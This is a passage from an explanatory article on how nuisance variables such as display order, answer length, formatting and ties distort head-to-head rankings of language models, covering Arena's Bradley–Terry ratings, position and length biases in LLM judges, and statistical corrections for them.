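# Nuisance variables in head-to-head comparisons of AI systems

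## How pairs of answers become a ranking, and what else can decide a vote

A head-to-head comparison of AI systems gives two of them the same task and asks a judge which did it better. The method is common for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because many chatbot tasks, such as writing a cover letter, have no answer key and are hard for a program to mark. Given enough verdicts, a statistical model assigns each system a rating, and the ratings determine the ranking. The ranking is meant to reflect the quality of the answers, but verdicts also depend on things like which answer was on the left, how long each one was, and how much bold type it had. Statisticians call such influences nuisance variables.

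The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Arena, a public website where anyone can compare two anonymous models for free. It began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena. The launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models on 4,700 votes from the first week. The project became a company called LMArena in 2025 and, according to Arena (2026), shortened its name on 28 January 2026. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports in *$100M in eight months* that by the end of June 2026 the whole platform, which also ranks image, video and coding systems, had more than 10 million monthly visitors and had collected 82 million votes. The ranking for everyday text chat is much smaller, and on 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) listed 427 models there, on 9,241,799 votes.

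### One battle

Suppose a visitor types a request to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. The site picks two models, sends the prompt to both, and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can vote immediately or continue the conversation with both models first. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible don't affect the ranking. Each comparison, from prompt to vote, is called a battle, and the site picks a new pair of models for the next prompt. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model's rating goes on the public list only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and usually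 more.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical reason for having visitors choose between two answers rather than mark each out of ten. With so many voters, it is hard to hold everyone to the same marking scheme, and picking the better answer needs no scheme. Later evidence supports this. Chen and colleagues followed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair, as voters became harder to please. But among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share showed no trend. This stability in relative judgements, even as absolute standards drifted, supports building rankings from pairs.

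### From votes to ratings

The usual tool for turning battles into ratings is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every AI model a single number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If a and b are equal, A's chance of winning is one half, and it approaches 1 as a increases relative to b. A's odds are its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, and the natural logarithm of those odds, called the log-odds, is simply a − b. Anything that helps A win can therefore be expressed as an addition to that difference, and most effects in this field are reported this way.

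The strengths can't be observed directly, so a computer estimates them by maximum likelihood, searching for the values that would make the recorded votes most probable. This is simple with two models. If A wins 640 of 1,000 battles against B, its odds of winning are 640 to 360, or 1.78. The log-odds are 0.58, so A's strength exceeds B's by 0.58. With hundreds of models, the search uses all the battles together and can use shared opponents to compare two models that have never met. The formula uses only differences in strength, so whoever runs the fit must first set one model's strength to an arbitrary value.

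Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits people, who improve and decline. In December 2023 Arena switched to Bradley–Terry, reasoning that the order of games need not matter because most language models do not change from month to month and the site had the full history of battles. The new ratings were also noticeably more stable.

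The chess scale survived the change. On it, a gap of 400 points means tenfold odds of winning. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, write out the formula, in which d is A's rating minus B's:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Setting the two formulas equal shows that one unit of log-odds is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174 rating points.

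| Rating gap (points) | Difference in log-odds | Stronger model's chance of winning |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 0.04 | 51% |
| 43 | 0.25 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 91% |

The first row is a real case from the text ranking of 22 November 2026, where seven points separated first place from second. With that gap, the leader would beat the runner-up in about 51 battles out of 100.

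The formula allows only for a winner and a loser, so ties need a separate rule. Arena adopted the simplest one, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side. A tie therefore pulls the two models' ratings together, though it may be poor evidence that the models are equally good. In the three sets of arena battles that Tang and colleagues examined, between 30% and 40% ended in a tie, and whether a battle did so was almost unrelated to how close the two ratings were. The prompt mattered more. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the very easiest prompts, presumably because any model can handle them. When the researchers stopped updating ratings after ties, the ratings predicted later battles 1 to 3% better in relative terms.

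### A language model as the judge

Human votes are slow to gather, and a developer comparing two versions of an unreleased model may want an answer by the next morning. Many tests therefore use another language model as the voter. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), they do this because a judge such as OpenAI's GPT-4 approximates human preferences that would be very expensive to collect. Chiang and colleagues name MT-Bench and AlpacaEval as two early examples of such tests.

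A common arrangement compares each model with a single baseline instead of a pool of rivals. The tester chooses a fixed list of prompts, stores the baseline's answers, and has the tested model answer the same prompts. For each prompt, an LLM judge is given the prompt and both answers and asked to choose the better one. The score is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the tested model beat the baseline. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 points over the baseline on the rating scale used for pools of rivals, though this lead reflects only that judge's preferences.

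That last qualification matters. An arena pools the tastes of a very large number of people, some of whom like long answers and some of whom don't. A test with one judge has one set of leanings, and they apply to every prompt and every model that takes the test. The baseline's habits enter too, since a judge that favours length is responding to the difference between two answers, and one of the two always comes from the baseline. (The length-controlled win rate is an attempt to undo this particular effect.)

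### Tilts and noise

A nuisance variable is a feature of a comparison that changes who wins but is not what the comparison is meant to measure. Which features qualify depends on the purpose. A company picking a chatbot for its customers may want the score to reflect that people like tidy headings, but a law firm that wants its contracts checked would rather have that preference removed. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced Arena's correction for style in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, where they accept that the choice of what to correct for is partly a matter of interpretation.

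Nuisance variables are easy to confuse with random noise, but collecting more votes only reduces the error from noise. Noise arises when, for example, two sensible people disagree about the same pair of answers, or visitors happen to spend a week asking about things one model handles well. Such accidents raise a rating about as often as they lower it, so they average out, although halving the error takes four times as many votes. A nuisance variable biases the votes in a consistent direction. If voters favor some feature, and one model shows that feature more often than its rivals, every new batch of votes contains the same bias, and the model's rating settles on the wrong value.

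The error margins on a leaderboard cover only random noise in the votes. Arena shows a confidence interval around each rating and uses these intervals to calculate a "rank spread", the range of places a model could plausibly hold. The best place in that range is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The intervals and rank spreads describe how far the ratings might move if the site collected new votes in the same way, from the same sort of people with the same leanings. Arena also gives less weight to pairings that come up often, and says that the scores therefore "remain unbiased" however it chooses the pairs. That claim applies only to how often models are paired, not to what sways voters.

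In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles it had created over the previous two months by converting a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the added votes narrowed the confidence intervals but were biased in two ways. They favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not have corrected either bias, so Arena added a term for each to the Bradley–Terry fit.

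### Why hidden names are not enough

Anonymity deals with the nuisance variable of reputation, since voters may favor an answer if they can see that it comes from a famous laboratory. Arena tries to keep conversations from revealing the models' names. Chiang and colleagues report that its early version discarded conversations containing words such as "GPT", "Claude" or "OpenAI". Since July 2025, a language model has also screened for prompts that try to make a model identify itself. According to Arena, such prompts account for less than 4% of votes.

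Even when the models' names are hidden, voters can see how each answer is written, and models differ in style. One tends to be terse, while another tends to use headings and bulleted lists, open by complimenting the question and close by offering further help. Li and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which model A is accurate but curt, while model B is weaker on substance but produces long, flowery, well-formatted text. A voter who prefers B's style will reward it without knowing which model wrote the answer.

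A second, more speculative route is that someone who uses one chatbot every day may recognise its way of writing, so its reputation influences the vote even though the site tries to hide which chatbot wrote the answer. It is hard to say how often this happens. Style control addresses the first route, which requires no recognition, by adding measured differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry fit.

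### A worked example

Suppose two models, X and Y, give equally good answers, but X ends each one with a short, friendly offer to help further. Voters like this slightly, and it adds an illustrative 0.25 to X's log-odds of winning. The true difference in strength is zero, so the total is 0 + 0.25. The first formula gives X's chance of winning as 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25)), or 56.2%. At 174 points per unit of log-odds, the leaderboard shows X about 43 points ahead of Y.

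A model that really was 43 points better, with no friendly ending, would also win 56.2% of its battles against Y, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the win count. Adding other opponents doesn't help, since X gets the same bonus against every rival that lacks the friendly ending. If a third of the battles ended in ties and each counted as half a win, the apparent gap would fall to about 29 points, but real gaps between models would shrink in roughly the same proportion.

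More votes make matters worse in one respect. Leaving ties aside, this is what the 95% confidence interval around the gap would look like if X won exactly its expected share:

| Battles between X and Y | Estimated gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 43 | −25 to 112 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 22 to 65 |
| 10,000 | 43 | 37 to 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 43 | 42.7 to 44.1 |

The correct answer is zero. After 100 battles, the interval contains zero, so a careful reader would not say which model is better. After 1,000, it excludes zero. After a million, X ranks ahead with a margin of error under one point, and a reader who trusts that margin will be more confident in the wrong answer than one who saw only 100 votes.

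An error of 43 points is large for a real leaderboard. In the sample table included with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, the top model's score has an interval of about ±6 points. On the text ranking of 22 November 2026, 26 points separated first place from tenth.

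## Display order: which answer is shown first

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where or when it appears. On a website, the first answer is usually on the left, and in the text that an LLM judge reads, it comes earlier. Display order is the easiest nuisance variable to study because a tester can swap two answers without changing a word of either, whereas removing a friendly closing line changes the answer itself.

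### Asking in both orders

The standard test is to show a judge the same pair of answers twice, once in each order. A judge that goes by position instead of content picks a different answer each time. Testers usually report how often the verdict changes after a swap and how often the judge picks the answer shown first.

A changed verdict after a swap doesn't by itself prove position bias, since many LLM judges are slightly random and may change their pick when asked the identical question again. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, found that Qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap and 10.5% after a plain repeat. Randomness alone can make a judge name different winners in the two orders at most half the time. The panel of judges in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) named different winners on 55.4% of pairs, and picked the first slot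 77.8% of the time. A reversal rate below one half could come from either mild position bias or randomness.

Early reports of order bias came from Zheng and colleagues, in the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, and from Wang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) cites the Zheng paper for a bias of between 25% and 75% with GPT-4 and Claude as judges. Another early test, in the multilingual study *PARIKSHA* (2024), did not find a problem. It repeated a tenth of the comparisons with the answers in reverse order, and both the human judges and the LLM judge gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time.

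### Judges of 2025 and 2026

Newer judges vary widely. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight of them on pairs in which both versions contain the same answer and an advertisement for the same product, placed at different points. Little separates the two versions, so display order has a good chance to decide. These are the results for overall preference when the advertisement carried a "Sponsored" label:

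| Judge | Picks the first version (ties excluded) | Verdict changes after a swap |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.4% | 13.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 47.2% | 14.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.3% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2% | 28.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.1% | 31.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.7% | 39.6% |

GPT-5.4 changed about one verdict in eight when the order was swapped but had no detectable lean towards either position, so its reversals look like indecision between near-identical texts. Six of the other seven judges leaned towards the second version. Claude models showed the same lean in other tests. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the second answer more than 60% of the time, while people split almost exactly evenly. The lean was most extreme in *BayesJudge*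 (2026), where Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in both orders. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first in both orders once.

Some judges are less affected by display order. In a test on persuasion, *PerSo* (2026) found that 12 of 15 models picked the first option between 45% and 58% of the time. But newer models can still be affected. *mimeo* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro repeated their verdicts when the order was swapped on 54% to 88% of pairs, depending on the experiment and the question. Those judges could also call ties, so the chance level is not 50%.

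The position a judge favours can change with the task. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), but in *BayesJudge* it picked the second slot in both orders ten times as often as it picked the first slot in both. Brocai and Becker (2026) saw such a reversal within one study, *Pair Difficulty Matters*. When GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict after the order was swapped, it had originally chosen the first text 97% of the time on school reading passages and 3% of the time on student essays. A correction estimated on one test may therefore be in the wrong direction for another.

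*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) suggests that some judges favor the second answer because it is closer to the instructions at the end of the prompt. Its judge agreed with people 63.0% of the time when the answer they had chosen came first and 69.3% when it came second. Closeness to the instructions can't explain why GPT-5.4-mini favored one position on passages and the other on essays.

### How much damage a reversal does

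Brocai and Becker argue that reversal rates exaggerate the harm to a ranking, because judges mostly reverse themselves on close pairs. On the reading passages, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 66% of pairs in the quarter closest in quality and 96% in the quarter furthest apart. A reversal between passages of similar quality amounts to a tie, which is roughly the right verdict. Gemma-3-4B, a small judge, kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs, while GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict on 78%. Yet Gemma-3-4B's ranking of the passages correlated with the human ranking at 0.68, about as well as GPT-5.4-nano's.

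This finding is a reasonable argument against choosing a judge by its reversal rate, though it comes from only six judges and two collections of school texts. It is less reassuring for comparisons between top-ranked models. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more when the contestants are similar, and the top models in Arena's text ranking are similar enough that the leader would win only about 54% of battles against the tenth-placed model.

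### Four controls

Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. Those are odds of 9 to 1, so being shown first adds 2.20 to an answer's log-odds of winning. Suppose also that, without position bias, the judge would prefer answer P to answer Q 62% of the time, which is 0.49 in log-odds. When P is shown first, its log-odds are 0.49 + 2.20 = 2.69, and it wins 93.6% of the time. When P is shown second, its log-odds are 0.49 − 2.20 = −1.71, and it wins 15.3% of the time.

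Randomising which answer comes first gives each model the favoured slot about equally often over many comparisons, so the bias no longer favours any model. This takes almost no effort, and skipping it can ruin a test. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) describe an earlier version of their own benchmark that always put the correct answer first, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked perfect. They withdrew that version after review found this and other faults.

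With **swap-and-average**, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and the tester averages the two verdicts. P's score in the example is the average of 93.6% and 15.3%, or 54.5%. Random order gives the same score in the long run, but the result varies more because chance determines how many pairs appear in the order that favours P. If the two verdicts on a pair are independent, detecting P's lead takes about 2.9 times as many verdicts with swap-and-average as with an unbiased judge, and about 7.5 times as many with random order.

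**Counting inconsistent verdicts as ties.** MT-Bench used a rule of this kind, under which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders. If the judge itself never calls a tie, and ties count as half a win, this gives the same result as swap-and-average, because one win and one loss also average to half a win. The methods differ when the judge picks answer P in one order and calls a tie in the other. Averaging gives P three quarters of a win, MT-Bench's rule gives it half, and a more lenient version gives it a full win.

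Some testers discard the inconsistent pairs instead. In the example, again assuming independent verdicts, this discards 80% of the data, and P wins 72.7% of the rest. An answer must now win twice, which squares its odds. This cancels the position bias but exaggerates P's lead.

**A position term.** The fourth control estimates the bias and subtracts it. The Bradley–Terry formula gains one number, β, for the advantage of the first slot:

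log-odds(first answer wins) = a − b + β

The fit estimates β along with the strengths a and b. A ranking based only on the strengths describes comparisons in which neither slot has an advantage, and P's figure returns to 62%.

| Treatment of the 90% judge | P's apparent win rate (true value 62%) |
|---|---:|
| P always first | 93.6% |
| Random order | 54.5% |
| Swap-and-average | 54.5% |
| Inconsistent verdicts count as ties | 54.5% |
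| Inconsistent verdicts discarded | 72.7% |
| Position term | 62.0% |

The last row requires data that can separate β from the strengths. If model A always appears before model B, every verdict depends on a − b + β, and no amount of data can separate β from a − b. Showing the pair in both orders makes this possible, because β is half the difference between A's log-odds of winning when shown first and when shown second. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, prove a more general condition, which some designs meet without repeating a pair. For example, suppose A appears before B, B before C, and C before A. The log-odds that the first model shown wins are a − b + β, b − c + β and c − a + β. The strengths cancel in the sum, which is 3β.

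Cai and colleagues also tested the position term on human-preference benchmarks, using five order-sensitive judges and swapping the usual order in only 5% of comparisons. A fit that ignored display order became markedly worse at predicting held-out human votes, while fits with a separate position term for each judge stayed stable. The term still assumes that the first slot has the same effect on every prompt, but the effect changes direction between tasks, so a single value can't fit them all.

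### Averaging leaves a weaker judge

The 54.5% in the table correctly puts P ahead but greatly understates its lead. On the rating scale, P's true lead is 85 points, but its apparent lead is 31. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of this loss and tests the calculation on real judges.

Some methods for combining several judges' verdicts estimate each judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its verdicts respond to a given difference in quality, and give more sensitive judges more influence. In one panel of 18, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B ranked 17th for sensitivity and picked the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs. If the fit has no position term, such a judge's low sensitivity could mean either that it doesn't respond to quality or that it strongly favors one position.

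OSCAR gives each judge a number for each trait:

log-odds(first answer wins) = γ(a − b) + β + length effect + family effect

Here γ is the judge's sensitivity and β is its position effect. The length effect depends on how much longer one answer is, and the family effect is the judge's bias towards models related to it. Ties count as half a win. Multiplying every strength by ten and dividing every γ by ten would leave every prediction unchanged, so the fit sets γ to 1 for one reference judge. It also makes the strengths sum to zero.

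The size of the loss follows from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steepest at 50% and flattens towards both ends. At a win probability p, its slope is p(1 − p). An unbiased judge comparing two nearly equal answers picks each about 50% of the time, where the slope is 0.25. The judge in the example picks a given answer 90% or 10% of the time, depending on the order, and the slope at both points is 0.09. A small improvement in an answer therefore changes this judge's win probabilities only 0.09/0.25, or 36%, as much. Averaging the two orders cancels the bias towards one position but leaves the slope at 0.09.

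Liu and colleagues express this using D, the chance of picking the first of two equal answers minus the chance of picking the second. In the example, D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so sensitivity falls to 1 − D² = 0.36 of its true value. The formula is exact for the slope where the answers are equal in quality and approximate for a fit to real quality gaps. Liu and colleagues also prove that a fit to order-averaged verdicts with the strengths held fixed gives a sensitivity above zero but below the true value, whatever the gaps.

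| Picks the first of two equal answers | D | Sensitivity left after averaging |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 55% | 0.10 | 99% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 96% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 84% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 64% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4% |

Mild position biases barely reduce a judge's sensitivity. Of the eight judges in *LLMAdBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest estimated position effect in the labelled comparisons, −0.87 in log-odds. By the formula, it keeps about 83% of its sensitivity, and GPT-5.4 keeps practically all of its own. With a single judge, the shrinkage narrows every gap on the leaderboard, so it need not change the order of the models. It does more harm in a panel, where it makes a position-biased judge look incompetent and lowers its influence.

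#### The test on real verdicts

Liu and colleagues reanalysed 65,208 judgments that another team had released. The judgments are in four collections, each with 10 to 20 judges. The largest collection has 990 questions, and they used 594 of them to estimate the models' strengths and each judge's position effect. On 198 other questions, they estimated each judge's sensitivity twice, first without the position effect and then with it. If the theory is right, the first estimate divided by the second should equal 1 − D².

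The observed ratios were close to the formula's predictions. Fifteen of the 18 judges gave usable ratios, and the correlation between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios was 0.99. Sensitivity rose for 14 of the 15 when the fit included position, and for Llama 4 Scout it went from 0.36 to 0.67. However, much of the correlation comes from two strongly biased judges, since most of the others had predicted ratios close to 1. One of the two, Gemma-3n-E4B, kept 47% of its sensitivity, while the formula predicted 38%. The three excluded judges had the strongest position effects, with D at 0.90 or above, and each had a sensitivity of zero in at least one of its two estimates. When a judge nearly always picks the same slot, its verdicts contain too little information about quality for a correction to work.

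Swap-and-average lowered the judges' measured sensitivity, as the theory predicts. Llama 4 Scout kept 54% of the sensitivity found by the fit with a position term, Gemma-3n-E4B kept 71%, and the median judge kept 93%, so the loss was small for most of this panel. Cai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically. After the two orders are averaged, the log-odds no longer rise linearly with the difference in strength, so Bradley–Terry ratings generally cannot reproduce them exactly.

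#### What changed in the rankings

Adding the position term cut prediction error on unseen verdicts by 14% to 23% across the four collections, measured by log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions. No other single term reduced the error as much. The position term also changed which three judges looked least sensitive in three of the four collections. In one of them, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th to 15th of 20 judges, so a tester who dropped the least sensitive judges without accounting for position would have dropped it for the wrong reason.

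In the MT-Bench collection, claude-v1 ranked first among six models when the verdicts of 20 LLM judges were fitted without a position term. Adding the term put GPT-4 first, and the whole order then matched a ranking that Liu and colleagues built from 1,689 human votes on the same answers. However, only two models from 2023 changed places, and the corrected strengths predicted individual human votes only slightly better, with log loss falling from 0.569 to 0.560. The comparison was also with a fit that ignored position altogether, so it doesn't show that swap-and-average would have chosen the wrong leader.

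Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where the true strengths are known. With 10,000 verdicts, OSCAR found the best of eight simulated models in 96 of 100 runs. When a fit included sensitivities but no bias terms, its 95% intervals contained the true value 55% of the time with 1,000 verdicts and 36% with 10,000. They generated the data from OSCAR's equation, which favours OSCAR, but the falling coverage shows the same problem as the example of the friendly ending.

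### Human voters

People generally show much weaker position effects than the more biased LLM judges. In *LLMAdBench*, people picked the left-hand version 50.8% of the time when the advertisement was labelled and 50.9% when it was not. The annotators behind *HelpSteer2-Preference* favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points, although, according to the paper, stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

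The largest of these human samples comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. As part of a wider study of presentation, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes that picked a winner. The left-hand model won 49.94% of them, a difference from 50% that chance easily explains. The 95% interval runs from about 49.7% to 50.2%, and its upper end corresponds to a left-side advantage of little more than one rating point. The share also stayed between 49.6% and 50.7% under each of the site's four ways of choosing models. Zilinskas and colleagues call the result consistent with the balanced way Compar:IA assembled the data, so it may partly reflect that assembly as well as voters' habits.

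By contrast, votes from Arena's converted one-model chats favoured the model on the left and models from the organisation whose model wrote the earlier turns, as described above. People who suddenly see two answers mid-chat may click the nearest one to get back to their conversation, which would favour the left, but Arena gave no cause for either bias in its note of 12 May 2026.

The two correcting terms, called is_direct_battle and same_org_indicator, are in the fits for Arena's text, vision, search and document rankings. The note doesn't print the equation, but the natural form is:

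log-odds(A beats B) = a − b + λ × direct + κ × same

A is the model on the left. "Direct" is 1 in a converted chat and 0 in an ordinary battle, so λ is the left-side advantage in converted chats only. "Same" is 1 if only A comes from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates λ and κ from the votes, and the ranking uses only the strengths. Arena published neither coefficient. If the left-hand model won 54% of converted battles between equally strong models, for example, λ would be 0.16, or 28 rating points.

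Random placement would stop the left-side advantage from helping any particular model, and if the left answer wins 54% of the time, the loss of sensitivity would be under 1%. The advantage from earlier turns is harder to remove because a company's model has it on either side. A company whose models people often choose for one-to-one chat would get this advantage in more battles than its rivals.

The meaning of κ is also less clear. If voters favour a familiar style because it continues the conversation smoothly, κ removes a nuisance. But if people opened a chat with that company's model because its answers suit them, κ also removes some of the preference the arena is meant to measure. The votes fit both explanations. Assigning the first model in a chat at random would help to separate them, because users' existing preferences would no longer affect which model they started with.

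## Answer length and the length-controlled win rate

Longer answers tend to beat shorter ones, and often deserve to. If two chatbots explain how to get a wine stain out of a shirt and only one covers wool as well as cotton, that answer will be longer and more useful. Length can also help an answer win when it is no better. Thorough answers are usually long, so a hurried reader may take length as a sign of thoroughness. A long answer is also harder to check, and someone who doesn't know the subject may more readily believe a wrong answer followed by several sentences of explanation.

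Researchers can't separate these causes by counting wins. They have to lengthen an answer without changing its content, which is hard to do exactly.

### The same content in more words

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length on 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. They told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else, then had it shorten the result. They compared these two rewrites so that neither text had the advantage of being an untouched original. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the longer version 33.7% of the time. Four reward models, which developers train to score answers as people would, preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, also disagreed with people, most on length and vagueness.

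Given roughly the same content, people mostly chose the shorter text. Arena visitors may behave differently, because Bharadwaj and colleagues paid their participants and required a written reason for every choice, which probably made them read more carefully. The rewriting also added content in one of the paper's illustrations, where a short sentence on the benefits of exercise grows into one that also mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. Some of that is new information, so a judge that prefers the longer version isn't necessarily making a mistake.

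Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, added a check for judges that respond only to length. In 50 padded pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded a short answer without adding facts, raising the average length from 64 words to 178. In 25 other pairs, Soumik cut a good answer from about 485 words to about 182, so the longer text was more complete. A judge that responds only to length would pick the longer text in both sets, while one that responds only to content would pick it only in the second. In the table, the lean is the share of padded pairs on which the judge picked the longer text minus the share on which it picked the shorter one.

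| Judge | Lean towards the longer text, padded pairs | Picks the complete answer, cut pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

All five judges recognised a complete answer, but Llama and the two Gemini models also rewarded filler. With only 50 pairs, the 95% margin of error can be as wide as ±0.28, so GPT-4o and Claude's apparent preference for shorter text may be chance. In 16 pairs, the attempted expansion came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored whichever text was longer, so those pairs are weak evidence about filler.

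Instructions to the judge can strengthen its preference for longer answers. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before choosing, GPT-4o's lean went from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Adding a scoring rubric and both display orders raised these to +0.28 and +0.14. Perhaps a judge that has to analyse both answers finds more to credit in the longer one. This full procedure also raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, so a tester who tuned the prompt for agreement alone would have increased the length bias without noticing.

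### Detail and padding

Cruder padding does not help an answer win. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-4 judge compare GPT-4's ordinary answers with altered ones. Answers pasted three times won less than half of their comparisons against the single copy, and answers stuffed with broad, unrelated details won far fewer. Asking GPT-4 for a comprehensive answer raised its win rate to 65.8%, and asking for a concise one lowered it to 16.0%.

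Hu and colleagues explain this by splitting an answer's appeal into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. On this account, longer answers win comparisons mainly because they contain more information, and pasting an answer three times makes it longer without adding any.

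The theory explains Soumik's padded pairs less well, since three of the five judges still favored fluent elaboration that added no new facts. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of useful information because irrelevant sentences can be unpredictable too.

The best evidence on how people respond to padding that is hard to check comes from an experiment on trust. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 179 participants a language model's answers to difficult multiple-choice and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Each answer came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none, leaving only a statement of how sure the model was.

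Long explanations made people more confident than short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning that the results were 25 times as probable if length mattered as if it didn't. But the extra text didn't help people spot errors. Given a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen incorrect one, participants were more confident in the correct one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation, compared with 50% by chance.

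Participants saw one answer at a time, so the experiment didn't measure head-to-head votes. It does suggest why people might dislike padding in one setting and reward it in another. Bharadwaj and colleagues used single-sentence questions, and their readers could probably see that the extra words added little. Length may influence readers more when they can't assess the content.

### Newer judges

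An early report, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), found that LLM judges tended to favour longer answers to creative writing tasks and agreed with people less often when people had preferred the shorter answer. Tests from 2025 and 2026 differ on how much of this bias remains.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026), whose models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, measured 21 judges' bias toward longer answers on MT-Bench and found it negligible. The largest value was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, compared judges' preference for longer answers with people's. GPT-4o-mini again had the largest bias, this time exceeding people's by 11.3 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B's bias exceeded people's by 9.9 points, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured length slightly less than people did. The two studies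 used different answers and measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that a judge with little length bias on one test can have a large one on another.

*PRIMEAPE* also reports a result that comes closer to holding quality fixed. When people called a pair a tie but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish, so a single length correction wouldn't suit every language.

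Two other recent studies also suggest that judges prefer longer answers, though neither controlled for content. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of systems that hold spoken conversations, length bias was 17.3% for LLM judges and 12.9% for people. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which examined judges that rank medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places for single questions and 3.00 places for six-turn conversations, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. A longer medical answer may well cover more of what the patient needs to know, so neither study shows how much of the preference is a mistake.

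Training can remove a reward model's bias toward long answers, but it sometimes overcorrects. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on correct and incorrect answers of different lengths. An older model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones at their normal lengths, but it often picked the correct answer once that answer had extra words. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to eliminate the bias toward verbosity, could instead score a concise wrong answer above a correct one. A tester therefore can't assume in advance whether a new judge's length bias favors longer or shorter answers.

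### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

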